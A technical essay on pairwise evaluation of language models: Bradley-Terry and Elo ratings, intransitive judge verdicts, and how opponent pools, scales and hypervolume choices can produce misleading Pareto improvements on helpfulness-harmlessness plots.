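There is a simple way to check whether any set of ratings could reproduce a table of win rates. The log-odds of i beating j are ln(p(i,j) / p(j,i)), and under the Bradley-Terry model they equal s(i) − s(j). Going round any three models, the strengths cancel, because [s(i) − s(j)] + [s(j) − s(k)] + [s(k) − s(i)] is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the converse also holds. Ratings can reproduce the table exactly if and only if

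ln(p(i,j) / p(j,i)) + ln(p(j,k) / p(k,j)) + ln(p(k,i) / p(i,k)) = 0

for every three models i, j and k.

In the running example, the three terms are 0.20 for A against B, 1.39 for B against C and −0.41 for C against A. They add up to about 1.18, so no ratings can fit exactly. In the first example, where A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 75%, the sum is only 0.15, so ratings can fit much more closely.

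The sum will almost never be exactly zero when it is computed from estimated win rates, so the evaluator has to allow for sampling error. With 100 independent comparisons of each pair and no ties, the standard error of the sum in the running example would be about 0.38, so 1.18 is too large to attribute comfortably to chance. The test also fails when one model wins every comparison with another, because the log-odds are then infinite.

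A ranking can still be right when the win rates fail the triple test, because the test detects any departure from the Bradley-Terry model, including those that distort only the predicted margins. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the log-odds around the cycle sum to 0.41 instead of 0, so no ratings can fit exactly. But strong stochastic transitivity holds, and a fit with equal numbers of comparisons per pair ranks the three correctly.

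Balduzzi and colleagues also show how to split a table into a part that ratings can express and a part they cannot. Let r(i) be model i's average log-odds against the whole pool, counting its log-odds against itself as zero. The transitive part of the result between i and j is r(i) − r(j), and the cyclic part is the remainder. In the running example, the averages for A, B and C are 0.202, 0.395 and −0.597.

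| | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 0.201 | −0.193 | 0.394 |
| B over C | 1.386 | 0.992 | 0.394 |
| C over A | −0.405 | −0.799 | 0.394 |

The cyclic part favours A over B, B over C and C over A by equal amounts, as in rock-paper-scissors, so it doesn't change any model's average. The transitive part alone puts B ahead of A. Adding the cyclic part back reverses that order and recovers A's 55% win rate against B.

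A table can have a large cyclic part without containing a cycle of preferences. Here, model A beats both other models, yet the cyclic part makes up 22% of the sum of squared log-odds. The cyclic part also depends on the pool. With only A and B there would be none, and each additional opponent changes the averages used to calculate it.

The transitive part puts B about 34 Elo points ahead of A, compared with 24.5 in the maximum-likelihood fit. The first comes from averaging log-odds, while the second comes from matching total wins. If the Bradley-Terry model fails, the two methods can even rank close models differently.

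### AlphaGo and Zen

Balduzzi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with eight programs that play Go. Seven were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, and the eighth was Zen, an older rival. One AlphaGo version used a value network, which estimates who is winning from a given position, and another used a policy network, which suggests promising moves.

| | Observed win rate | Win rate predicted by Elo |
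| --- | --- | --- |
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

These results form a cycle, and Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Much of the error comes from the policy version's perfect record against Zen. The policy version loses to the value version 70% of the time, yet it averages 65% among these three programs, while the value version averages 55%. The Elo predictions come from a fit to all eight programs, so results against the other five also affect them.

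A richer rating can represent cyclic patterns. Balduzzi and colleagues gave each program two extra numbers to capture them, and the predicted win rate of the value version over the policy version became 72%. The new ratings also gave the correct winner in the other two pairings. But each program then has three numbers, so it no longer has a single position on an axis.

The cycle includes a program from outside the AlphaGo family. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) studied the same data and found no intransitive behaviour among versions of AlphaGo alone. This is some reason to expect less intransitivity in a pool of closely related models, but the evidence comes from one family of programs playing a game with a definite winner. Pools of language-model variants also often include an unrelated baseline, such as GPT-4o in Beikzadeh and colleagues' study of psychotherapy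 models.

### Elo often predicts well even when the model is wrong

Tang and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of ratings. They tested the Bradley-Terry model on seven datasets from games and sports and one from Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all eight. They then used several rating systems to predict each result from the results before it. Their version of Elo updates the ratings after every comparison, as in chess, and with enough data and small enough updates it settles at the Bradley-Terry fit.

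Elo and two similar systems, which also give each player a single strength, predicted outcomes better than more flexible methods on most of the datasets. On the Chatbot Arena data, with 129 models and about 1.5 million comparisons, Elo's average log loss was 0.6607, compared with 0.6619 for predicting from each pair's own past record and 0.6611 for a rating that can represent cycles. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better, and guessing 50% every time scores 0.693.

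Tang and colleagues explain the result by the amount of data available. A method can predict poorly because its assumptions are wrong or because it has too little data to estimate its parameters. Rating 129 language models takes 129 parameters, but giving each pair its own win rate takes 8,256. When data are scarce, the errors in estimating so many parameters outweigh the benefit of more accurate assumptions. When data are plentiful, more flexible methods often predict better, as they did for decks in the card game Hearthstone. The Chatbot Arena data are also plentiful, yet even in hindsight the best fit that allowed cycles was barely better than the best fit without them, so a single scale loses little predictive accuracy across that whole pool.

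Average accuracy says little about whether the ratings order two close variants correctly, however, because a mistake about their order barely changes the average. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time and the ratings predict 48%. This reverses their order but adds only about 0.003 to the log loss per comparison of that pair. In a pool of 20 models, which has 190 pairs, the mistake raises the average loss by less than 0.00002, a small fraction of the differences between rating systems in the study. Tang and colleagues found that systems with better predictions also got more pairwise orders right, but this too was an average over all pairs, most of which may be easy to order. They conclude that Elo "can not be blindly trusted" for ranking.

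Rankings of close models on public leaderboards can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the few votes whose removal would most change a Bradley-Terry ranking. They found that removing 0.003% of the matches, or three in every 100,000, can be enough to change the model in first place. This is a worst case, since they chose the votes deliberately, but it indicates how narrow the lead at the top can be.

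*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports on an even closer pair, the same model submitted to Chatbot Arena twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was statistical noise. That is a fair reading, and it means a 17-point lead with intervals of about 20 points either side cannot establish which of two variants is better.

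A round-robin of a few variants also has denser data than the sparse datasets on which Elo works best. Beikzadeh and colleagues had verdicts on 600 questions for each pair. With that many independent comparisons, a head-to-head win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The running example's fit is off by 8.5 points on every win rate, so for a pool like that one, replacing the direct result with a fitted prediction would add much more error than it removed.

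## How often are comparisons of language models intransitive?

AI judges rarely produce cycles on a single prompt, and cycles are even rarer when win rates are averaged over many prompts. Failures of strong stochastic transitivity without a cycle appear to be more common, and they are enough to let two models swap ranks when the pool of models changes.

Published rates of intransitivity vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Some look for cycles among the verdicts on a single prompt, and others look for cycles among win rates averaged over many prompts. The averages may also break the strong condition without containing a cycle, as in the running example. Cycles on single prompts may not appear in the averages, because they can run in opposite directions and cancel out. Averages can also form a cycle even if the judge is consistent on every prompt.

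### Twenty models on AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues studied all of these levels, using 20 models and the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. Their judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, gave a probability that one answer was better than the other, and the researchers averaged this probability over both orders of the answers. For single prompts, they picked four sets of three models according to how far apart the models were on AlpacaEval's leaderboard. The table shows the share of prompts with a contradiction. The wider count treats averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties and includes contradictions that involve ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C.

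| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, ties included | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties included | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (all far apart) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
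| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo's judgments contradicted each other on about 4% of prompts when the models were well separated and 8.5% when they were similar. Most of these contradictions involved ties. Even for the similar models, true cycles occurred on only 23 of the 805 prompts.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the averaged win rates of all 20 models, which form 1,140 sets of three. When they simulated using only one verdict per pair, in a random order, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

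Their test of baselines provides the evidence for milder violations. They produced 20 rankings of the 20 models by using each model in turn as the baseline for win rates. Under strong stochastic transitivity, these rankings would all agree, apart from ties. But only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all of them, and on average two rankings placed 61% of the models in the same position.

These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement. A model that drops five places moves five others up by one, and sampling error alone can swap the ranks of models that are nearly equal. But some differences are not tiny. GPT-4-Turbo scored 50% against GPT-4o, yet it scored 72% against Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o scored 68%. If the strong condition held and GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were exactly equal, they would have scored the same against Claude 3 Opus.

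Xu and colleagues also found evidence in favour of the round-robin. After they adjusted for the judge's bias towards long answers, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking was 95.0% for AlpacaEval's single baseline and 96.4% for a round-robin with Bradley-Terry ratings. The Kendall correlation, which is based on how many pairs are in the same order, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. Of the 190 pairs, 13 were in the opposite order to Chatbot Arena's, down from 17. The gain is modest but plausible, since averaging over 19 opponents reduces the effect of each one's peculiarities. However, these 20 models came from many developers, much like those that Chatbot Arena ranks, so a pool of checkpoints might not bring the same benefit.

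### Newer judges and broader counts

Both of these judges are several generations old. The newest judges in the studies that follow had the lowest rate of cycles, although they judged a different kind of text. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and on 200 student essays. For every judge, the percentage of sets of three that formed cycles rounded to 0.0%.

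In 3.6 to 29.3% of sets, a judge could not distinguish A from B or B from C but could distinguish A from C. This is not necessarily a mistake, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found more cycles when judges compared long answers, most of them written by people on Reddit and Stack Exchange. The rate of cycles was 4.7% with GPT-4o as the judge, 12.2% with Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% with Gemini-2.5-Flash.

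The denominator probably explains part of the difference. Jahan and colleagues excluded a set of three answers as untestable if one answer had won the first two comparisons, because the third could not then create a cycle. If they also excluded sets where one answer had lost both, and listed the three answers in arbitrary order, about two thirds of the consistent sets would drop out but none of the cyclic ones. The rates would then correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all sets of three.

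Cycles can be rare overall but still occur on many prompts. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four older judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, compare eight systems' summaries of 30 articles. Depending on the judge and the criterion, 0.8 to 4.1% of sets of three systems were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Yet 33 to 67% of the articles had at least one cycle.

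Many articles can have a cycle even when few sets of three summaries are cyclic, because eight summaries form 56 such sets. If 0.8% of sets are cyclic and the cycles occur independently, about 36% of articles will have at least one. When Llama-3.1-70B judged coherence, 0.8% of sets were cyclic and 33% of articles had a cycle.

Some judges' cycles were more concentrated in particular articles. On coherence, 4.1% of Mistral-Small's sets of three systems were cyclic. If those cycles had fallen independently, about 90% of articles would have had at least one, but only half did, and one article had 17 cyclic sets out of 56. Gupta and Kumar also tried removing all cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible. The resulting rankings of the eight systems did not consistently agree with human ratings better than rankings by plain win rate did, which suggests that the cycles had little effect on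 the overall order.

Broader definitions give much higher figures. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, report 15.22% for Llama-3.1-70B, but they looked at sets of four or five answers and counted a set if it contained any contradiction, including those with ties. Most of the contradictions came from ties.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 67.96% of answers for Qwen2.5-Max on AlpacaEval prompts belong to a group linked by a loop of preferences, where a tie counts as a preference in both directions. Because ties count this way, the measure can reach 100% even when a judge produces no cycle of clear preferences. This happens, for example, if a judge ties each pair of neighbours in a ranking of seven answers but orders every other pair correctly, since the ties link all seven answers.

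### Averages over many contests

There is also evidence outside AlpacaEval that cycles nearly disappear in averages. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), 11 models debated the answers to benchmark questions, and their 55 head-to-head win rates contained one marginal violation of transitivity. Stronger models typically won 70 to 90% of these debates, so most of the models were easy to rank.

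*GENSTRAT* (2026) tested 12 models in strategic games played for chips. In 41 of the 47 pairs that met, the model ranked higher on the overall leaderboard also had the better average margin, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. This check is more relevant to trade-off plots than a count of cycles because it finds pairs whose direct result contradicts their ranking. The choice of outcome measure mattered more here than intransitivity, since a Bradley-Terry ranking based on games won rather than chips had a correlation of only 0.77 with the leaderboard.

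Neither pool consisted of closely related variants. The results show that averages can be orderly when models differ clearly, but they are weaker evidence about closely matched models with different strengths.

### Position bias and close answers

A judge with position bias favours an answer because it comes first or second. This bias can decide the verdict when two answers are nearly equal, and three such verdicts may contradict one another. For the three most similar models, Xu and colleagues separated the 217 prompts on which GPT-4-Turbo kept all its preferences when the order of the answers was swapped from the 588 on which at least one preference flipped. Contradictions, including those involving ties, occurred on one prompt in the first group and 67 in the second.

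This does not prove that position bias caused the 67 contradictions, because a verdict is also more likely to flip when the answers are close. Better evidence is that, with GPT-4-Turbo, averaging the results from both orders produced 17 to 44% fewer contradictions than assigning the order at random. The reduction was smallest for the three most similar models, so much of their inconsistency must have another cause.

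Contradictions can increase even as position bias falls. When GPT-4-Turbo had to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the number of steady prompts rose from 217 to 301, but the number with contradictions also rose, from 68 to 153.

A low cycle rate is weak evidence that a judge is good, because a strongly biased judge can also produce few cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one preference after a swap on more than 96% of prompts, yet it produced cycles on 2% or fewer. Xu and colleagues suspect that once the effects of order cancel out, other fixed biases decide its verdicts. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a method that picks a ranking at random and reports every comparison accordingly. Its results are perfectly transitive within one run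 but useless across runs.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges are less consistent when answers are close in quality. It used two sets of answers to the same 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of clearly different ability each wrote one answer per question. In the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six. Thirteen AI judges compared every pair in both orders, and inconsistency roughly tripled from the easy set to the hard one. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent judge, gave incompatible verdicts in the two orders for 7.2% of pairs in the easy set and 25.0% in the hard set. For GPT-5-Chat, the figures were 14.3% and 43.6%.

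Feng and colleagues also calculated the minimum number of verdicts that must change to make the ranking consistent, with ties allowed. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on the hard set, the average was 4.1 of the 30 verdicts per question. Order flips account for at least 3.75 of these, since each flipped pair needs at least one change. That leaves about 0.3 for contradictions between different pairs, so the large increase on close answers comes mostly from order flips within single pairs, not from cycles.

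People were inconsistent too. When 20 graduate-level annotators judged a sample of the questions, 33.2% of pairs in the hard set received incompatible verdicts in the two orders, and a consistent ranking required 6.5 changes. Flips account for about 5 of these changes. Other contradictions account for the remaining 1.5, which is several times the figure for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Different people judged the two orders of each pair, so disagreements between annotators probably contributed.

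### Criteria that change from pair to pair

A judge may also apply different standards to different pairs. It might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for tone and C over A for brevity, each time deciding by the most obvious difference. Feng and colleagues call this situational preference. To test the idea, they had judges write their criteria once per question and use them for every pair, which cut order flips by 16.1% and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking by 11.0%. Xu and colleagues saw a smaller benefit from a checklist, which reduced the number of prompts with contradictions from 68 to 64.

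Fixed criteria can also produce cycles if the judge goes by the majority of them, as in the earlier example of accuracy, brevity and tone. Gordienko and colleagues found such majority cycles in HELM's exam results. For each exam subject, they searched all 20 sets of three measures that can be drawn from six, and counted the subject if any set produced a cycle. Their results therefore show how easily cycles can occur, but not how common they are under any particular set of criteria.

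### How consistent verdicts can add up to a cycle

Average win rates can form a cycle even when the judge makes no mistakes, if different models are best at different kinds of prompt. Suppose an evaluation has equal numbers of coding problems, requests for advice and factual questions, and the judge ranks the three models the same way on every prompt of a given type.

| Prompt type | Order of the answers, best first | A against B | B against C | C against A |
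| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | A, B, C | win | win | loss |
| Advice | B, C, A | loss | win | win |
| Facts | C, A, B | win | loss | win |
| Win rate over all prompts | | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Each model in the cycle beats the next by 2 to 1. More prompts or a better judge would not remove the cycle, because it reflects real differences in what the models do well.

A consistent ranking of three answers can match at most two of the three wins in such a cycle, so the three win rates can add up to at most 200%. At least one must be 67% or lower.

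With these three types of prompts, the averages form a cycle whenever each type makes up less than half of the total. If 60% are coding problems and the other two types have 20% each, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. There is no cycle, but strong stochastic transitivity still fails because it requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time.

As before, near-copies of A can turn such a failure into a reversal. If the pool has four or more models equivalent to A, counting A itself, C gets a higher round-robin win rate than B, even though B beats C directly.

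A single model's choices may also be intransitive. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two cities was larger, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. On the last task, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

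If a model has one underlying ranking and adds independent random noise to each choice, its choice rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues found violations too large for sampling error to explain in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained when question wording and option order were held fixed.

A mixture of several Bradley-Terry rankings, in which each choice comes from one ranking drawn at random, often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on the runaway-car task, the fitted mixture spread its weight over the equivalent of 4.9 rankings.

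Several latent rankings thus plausibly explain some of the apparent incoherence, but not all of it. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit put almost all its weight on one ranking, so the violations there presumably have another cause. The experiments also covered models' own choices about jokes and cities, not their judgments of other models' answers.

### What to expect from variants of one model

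No published study appears to have measured intransitivity in a pool of variants trained from the same base model. Feng and colleagues' hard set comes closest, and it suggests that judges will often give unstable verdicts on variants with similar answers. It cannot show whether win rates averaged over many prompts would be inconsistent too, because its six answers to each prompt are sampled from the same model. None of the six would be consistently better across prompts, so their head-to-head win rates would all approach 50%. Variants differ more systematically because they are trained differently.

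The type of difference between variants probably matters as much as its size. If successive checkpoints improve on most kinds of prompt together, they will rank similarly on each kind, and the averages should be fairly consistent. AlphaGo's own versions showed no intransitive behaviour, which is consistent with this. Variants trained for different aims, such as Beikzadeh and colleagues' empathy-only and multi-objective models, are more likely to win on different prompts, so a failure of the strong condition is more plausible.

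Round-robin win rates can also reverse a direct result more easily when two variants are close, because results against the other models can outweigh a small margin. When A beats B 52% to 48% in a pool of seven models, B gets the higher round-robin win rate if its average win rate against the other five is more than 0.8 percentage points above A's. If A had won 70% to 30%, B's average would need to be more than 8 points above A's.

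## Can a plot show a Pareto improvement that direct comparison contradicts?

Yes, a trade-off plot can place B above and to the right of A even though A beats B on both axes when a judge compares them directly. This can happen with just one other model in the pool. Below, one model dominates another if it is a Pareto improvement on it.

### One pair of models, three plots

Suppose A beats B on 55% of the helpfulness prompts and 55% of the harmlessness prompts, and these results never change. If the pool contains only A and B, A scores 55% on both axes and B scores 45%, so A dominates.

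If we now add C from the running example and assume the same results on both axes, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. B's win rate rises to 62.5% on each axis and A's to only 57.5%. The plot now shows B as a Pareto improvement on A.

Another model, D, matches C on helpfulness but loses to A 80% of the time and to B 75% of the time on harmlessness. If D replaces C, A's harmlessness score is 67.5% and B's is 60%. B still leads on helpfulness, so A and B now appear to trade off helpfulness against harmlessness.

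| Pool | A (helpfulness, harmlessness) | B (helpfulness, harmlessness) | What the plot suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 55%, 55% | 45%, 45% | A dominates B |
| A, B and C | 57.5%, 57.5% | 62.5%, 62.5% | B dominates A |
| A, B and D | 57.5%, 67.5% | 62.5%, 60% | B is more helpful, A is safer |

If the pool includes both C and D, B dominates again, with win rates of 68.3% and 66.7% compared with A's 58.3% and 65.0%. Bradley-Terry ratings fitted to these full round-robins would lead to the same conclusions.

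For B to dominate, the order has to flip on both axes, but a single cause can produce both flips. For example, A and C may tie often on both kinds of prompt because they come from the same training run.

When the direct results are a trade-off, a single flip creates a false Pareto improvement. Suppose A still beats B 55% of the time on helpfulness, but B wins 60% of their harmlessness comparisons. C has its usual results on helpfulness, and on harmlessness it loses to A 70% of the time and to B 75%. B then scores 62.5% on helpfulness and 67.5% on harmlessness, against 57.5% and 55% for A. A developer who trained B to be safer could claim that it lost no helpfulness, even though A wins the direct helpfulness comparison. This is probably the more likely mistake in practice, since safety training often reduces helpfulness slightly, and a small direct loss is the easiest to outweigh with results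 against other opponents.

A direct comparison can show whether one model is a Pareto improvement over another only if the evaluator runs it separately for each quality. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) plots harmlessness against helpfulness and also reports its method's win rates against rival methods. But its judge considers both qualities together and gives priority to harmlessness, so a model could win by being less harmful even if it is also less helpful.

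### When dominance is the same in every pool

If strong stochastic transitivity holds on each axis, none of these reversals can happen. The condition can be stated for sets of three models or, as Shah and colleagues do, using a single order of all the models. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018) found no published proof that the two versions are equivalent, so they gave one in *To stay discovered*.

The order for helpfulness may differ from the order for harmlessness. If A beats B on both axes, A has the higher average on both in every pool that includes the two. If they are level on one axis, their averages on that axis are also equal, because the condition gives them the same win rate against every other model. If A beats B on one axis and B beats A on the other, the averages show the same trade-off in every pool.

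A claim about one pair needs less than this. Take a fixed set of models from which an evaluator may assemble any pool, with as many exact copies of each opponent as they like. A dominates B in all of these pools if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- In direct comparison, A beats B on at least one axis and loses on neither.
- On both axes, A does at least as well as B against every other model in the set.

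In the example, C breaks the second condition on both axes and D breaks it on helpfulness. Even if a claim passes this test, adding an opponent from outside the set could overturn it.

Rescaling the scores on each axis also leaves dominance unchanged, as long as it preserves their order. *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Tu, Gandy and colleagues, 2022) notes that, for trade-offs in general, applying an increasing function to each objective leaves the set of undominated options unchanged. A plot of round-robin win rates therefore shows the same dominance relations as a plot of the Elo ratings fitted to the same round-robin.

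### Bends and slopes depend on the scale

Readers often look for more than dominance in a plot, such as the knee of the frontier, the point where it bends outwards, after which each gain in one quality requires a much larger loss of the other. Unlike dominance, a knee can disappear when the scale changes, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly.

Suppose an evaluator compares three variants with one fixed baseline. Each win rate then converts directly to an Elo lead over that baseline.

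| Variant | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness in Elo points | Harmlessness in Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 50% | 95% | 0 | 512 |
| Y | 80% | 80% | 241 | 241 |
| Z | 95% | 50% | 512 | 0 |

In percentages, Y is an obvious knee. Moving from X to Y gains 30 points of helpfulness and loses 15 points of harmlessness, while moving from Y to Z gains 15 points of helpfulness and loses 30 of harmlessness. Y lies well outside the straight line between X and Z, whose midpoint is 72.5% on each axis.

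In Elo points, moving from X to Y gains 241 on one axis and loses 271 on the other, and moving from Y to Z gains 271 and loses 241. The midpoint between X and Z is 256 on each axis, while Y is at 241, so Y falls below the line between them and the frontier bends inwards. This happens because Elo stretches the scale near 100%, so going from 80% to 95% takes more points than going from 50% to 80%. All three variants are on the frontier in both plots, but someone who added the two coordinates would choose Y on the percentage plot and either X or Z on the Elo plot.

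One advantage of percentages for judging a bend is that a random mixture of two variants lies on the straight line between them. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), which plots the accuracy of AI agents against their cost, requires its frontiers to be convex so that any mixture of two neighbouring agents also lies on the frontier. The same reasoning works for win rates against a fixed baseline. If a developer sends each prompt to X or Z at random, with equal chances, the mixture gets 72.5% on both axes, halfway along the line between X and Z. Y beats that mixture on both axes. In Elo points the mixture scores only 168 on each axis, far below the midpoint of the line, so the inward bend at Y on the Elo plot doesn't mean that mixing X and Z would be better.

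The slope between two variants also depends on the pool, because the same Elo lead produces a larger gap in round-robin win rate against close opponents than against weak ones. If a variant gains as much Elo in helpfulness as it loses in harmlessness, the plot can therefore show the gain as larger than the loss in one pool and smaller in another.

### A larger area can be an artefact

Researchers often reduce a frontier to one number, the hypervolume. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines it as the size of the region that the points dominate, bounded by a chosen reference point. With two axes, this is an area. Recent work on alignment uses hypervolume to compare methods. For example, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) reports that its method has the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives tested.

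As Tu and colleagues explain, a frontier that dominates another always has the larger area, but a frontier can have the larger area without dominating. When neither frontier dominates, the comparison can depend on arbitrary choices. Suppose method P produces only variant Y, at 80% on both axes. Method Q produces two specialists, one at 60% for helpfulness and 95% for harmlessness, and the other the reverse.

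| Scale and reference point | Area for P | Area for Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win rates, from 60% on each axis | 400 | 0 |
| Win rates, from 50% on each axis | 900 | 800 |
| Win rates, from 40% on each axis | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| Elo points, from 0 (equal to 50%) on each axis | 58,000 | 67,100 |

P has the larger area in the first two rows and Q in the last two. Converting to Elo can change the winner because it stretches some parts of the axis more than others, whereas multiplying an axis by a constant would scale both areas equally. Moving the reference point also changes the winner, even when the scale stays the same. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) warns of the measure's "heavy dependency" on the reference point.

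The reference point can also make a comparison depend on which models are in the pool, even when each model's coordinates don't. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for training models to be helpful and harmless. It measures results with reward models, which score each response separately, so another method's results don't change a model's coordinates. But it sets the reference point at the worst values seen across all its experiments. Under that rule, P and Q alone would have a reference point of 60% on each axis, and P would win by 400 to 0. Adding one poor model that scores 40% on both axes would move the reference point and put Q ahead.

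Tan and colleagues also report the inverted generational distance, for which lower is better. They collect the undominated points from all the methods into a reference frontier, then average the distance from each of its points to the tested method's nearest point. Near-duplicates can decide this comparison too. With only P and Q, the distance is 16.7 for P and 8.3 for Q. If a third method adds four variants close to Y, at (77, 83), (78.5, 81.5), (81.5, 78.5) and (83, 77), the reference frontier becomes crowded there, and the distances become 9.0 for P and 16.1 for Q.

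### A frontier describes the variants someone trained

A model's place on the frontier depends on which other models the developer trained. In Beikzadeh and colleagues' study of psychotherapy models, both multi-objective variants dominate the merged model. If those two variants were removed and the other coordinates stayed the same, the merged model would be the safest of the three remaining trained variants and would join the frontier. In an actual round-robin, removing them would also change the remaining models' average win rates, so the old plot can't show where the new frontier would be.

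Training choices can also change the frontier of a single method. Lee and colleagues train one model that reads the desired weights in its prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful, and they plot its scores at different weights. Sampling mostly balanced weights during training was adequate for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the frontier for humour and helpfulness collapsed. Sampling weights near the extremes restored it. A gap or sharp bend in a frontier may therefore come from the training schedule rather than from a conflict between the two qualities.

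### Better on average, worse for some

Even a direct win on both axes is an average over prompts. Suppose 80% of the helpfulness prompts are everyday requests and the rest are medical questions. A beats B 60% of the time on the everyday requests but only 35% of the time on the medical questions, so its overall win rate is again 55%. But replacing B with A makes the assistant less helpful for people with medical questions. If medical questions made up more than 40% of the prompts, B would win overall.

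Differences between groups of users can have the same effect. In *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided Arena votes by the language of the prompt. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two different language groups, drawn according to their share of the data, would disagree about which model was better. For the five most disputed pairs, the rate was 42 to 47%. For example, Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the non-English groups substantially preferred Gemini. These five pairs do not show how often a typical pair reverses.

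Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the mixture of models that maximizes the win rate in the worst-served group. On the Arena data, the standard method they built on selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while theirs mixed four models. On votes held back for testing, their mixture raised the win rate for the worst-served groups and modestly lowered it for the best-served.

The paper also proves that its method never selects a model if another has a larger margin against every opponent in every group. This condition is a stricter, group-by-group version of the test for a single pair. To meet it on a trade-off plot, A would have to do better than B against every opponent, in every group and on both axes.

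Few new variants are likely to pass such a test, and dividing the prompts more finely makes it harder to pass. If every prompt counted as its own group, A would fail because B gives the better answer on 45% of them. A developer who claims a Pareto improvement can reasonably ignore scattered losses like these, but not a consistent loss on medical questions or among speakers of one language, because the same people bear it each time.

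## How much of an apparent improvement could be chance or selection?

An apparent Pareto improvement can be entirely due to chance and selection. If a developer compares 20 variants with a baseline and all 21 models are equally good, at least one variant will appear to beat the baseline on both axes about 83% of the time. Unlike the reversals described so far, which persist with unlimited data, the errors in this section come from having a limited number of prompts and many variants to choose from.

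### The error in a single comparison

If two models are equally good and never tie, each verdict is like a coin toss. The standard error of a win rate, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

for a true win rate p and N independent prompts. With 500 prompts and p at 50%, this comes to 2.2 percentage points. Near 50%, one percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points, so the error is about 15.5 Elo points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured win rate of 54% on 500 prompts is still compatible with two equal models.

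Ties reduce the standard error of a win rate, but they reduce the winner's margin over 50% by more. If 40% of comparisons tie, the standard error falls by 23% and the margin by 40%.

Small differences take many prompts to detect. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, a comparison needs about 780 prompts if the true win rate is 55% and about 4,900 if it is 52%.

Published intervals are similar in size. Each model in *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* played at least 400 matches. The formula gives an interval of ±34 Elo points for 400 matches, and the paper reports about ±30 to 39. *GraphForge* (2026) compared a model with a variant given an extra stage of training. The variant led by 7 Elo points in one software setup and 11 in another, but the 95% intervals for its lead ran from −43 to +54 and from −35 to +56.

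### Why the prompt is the unit to resample

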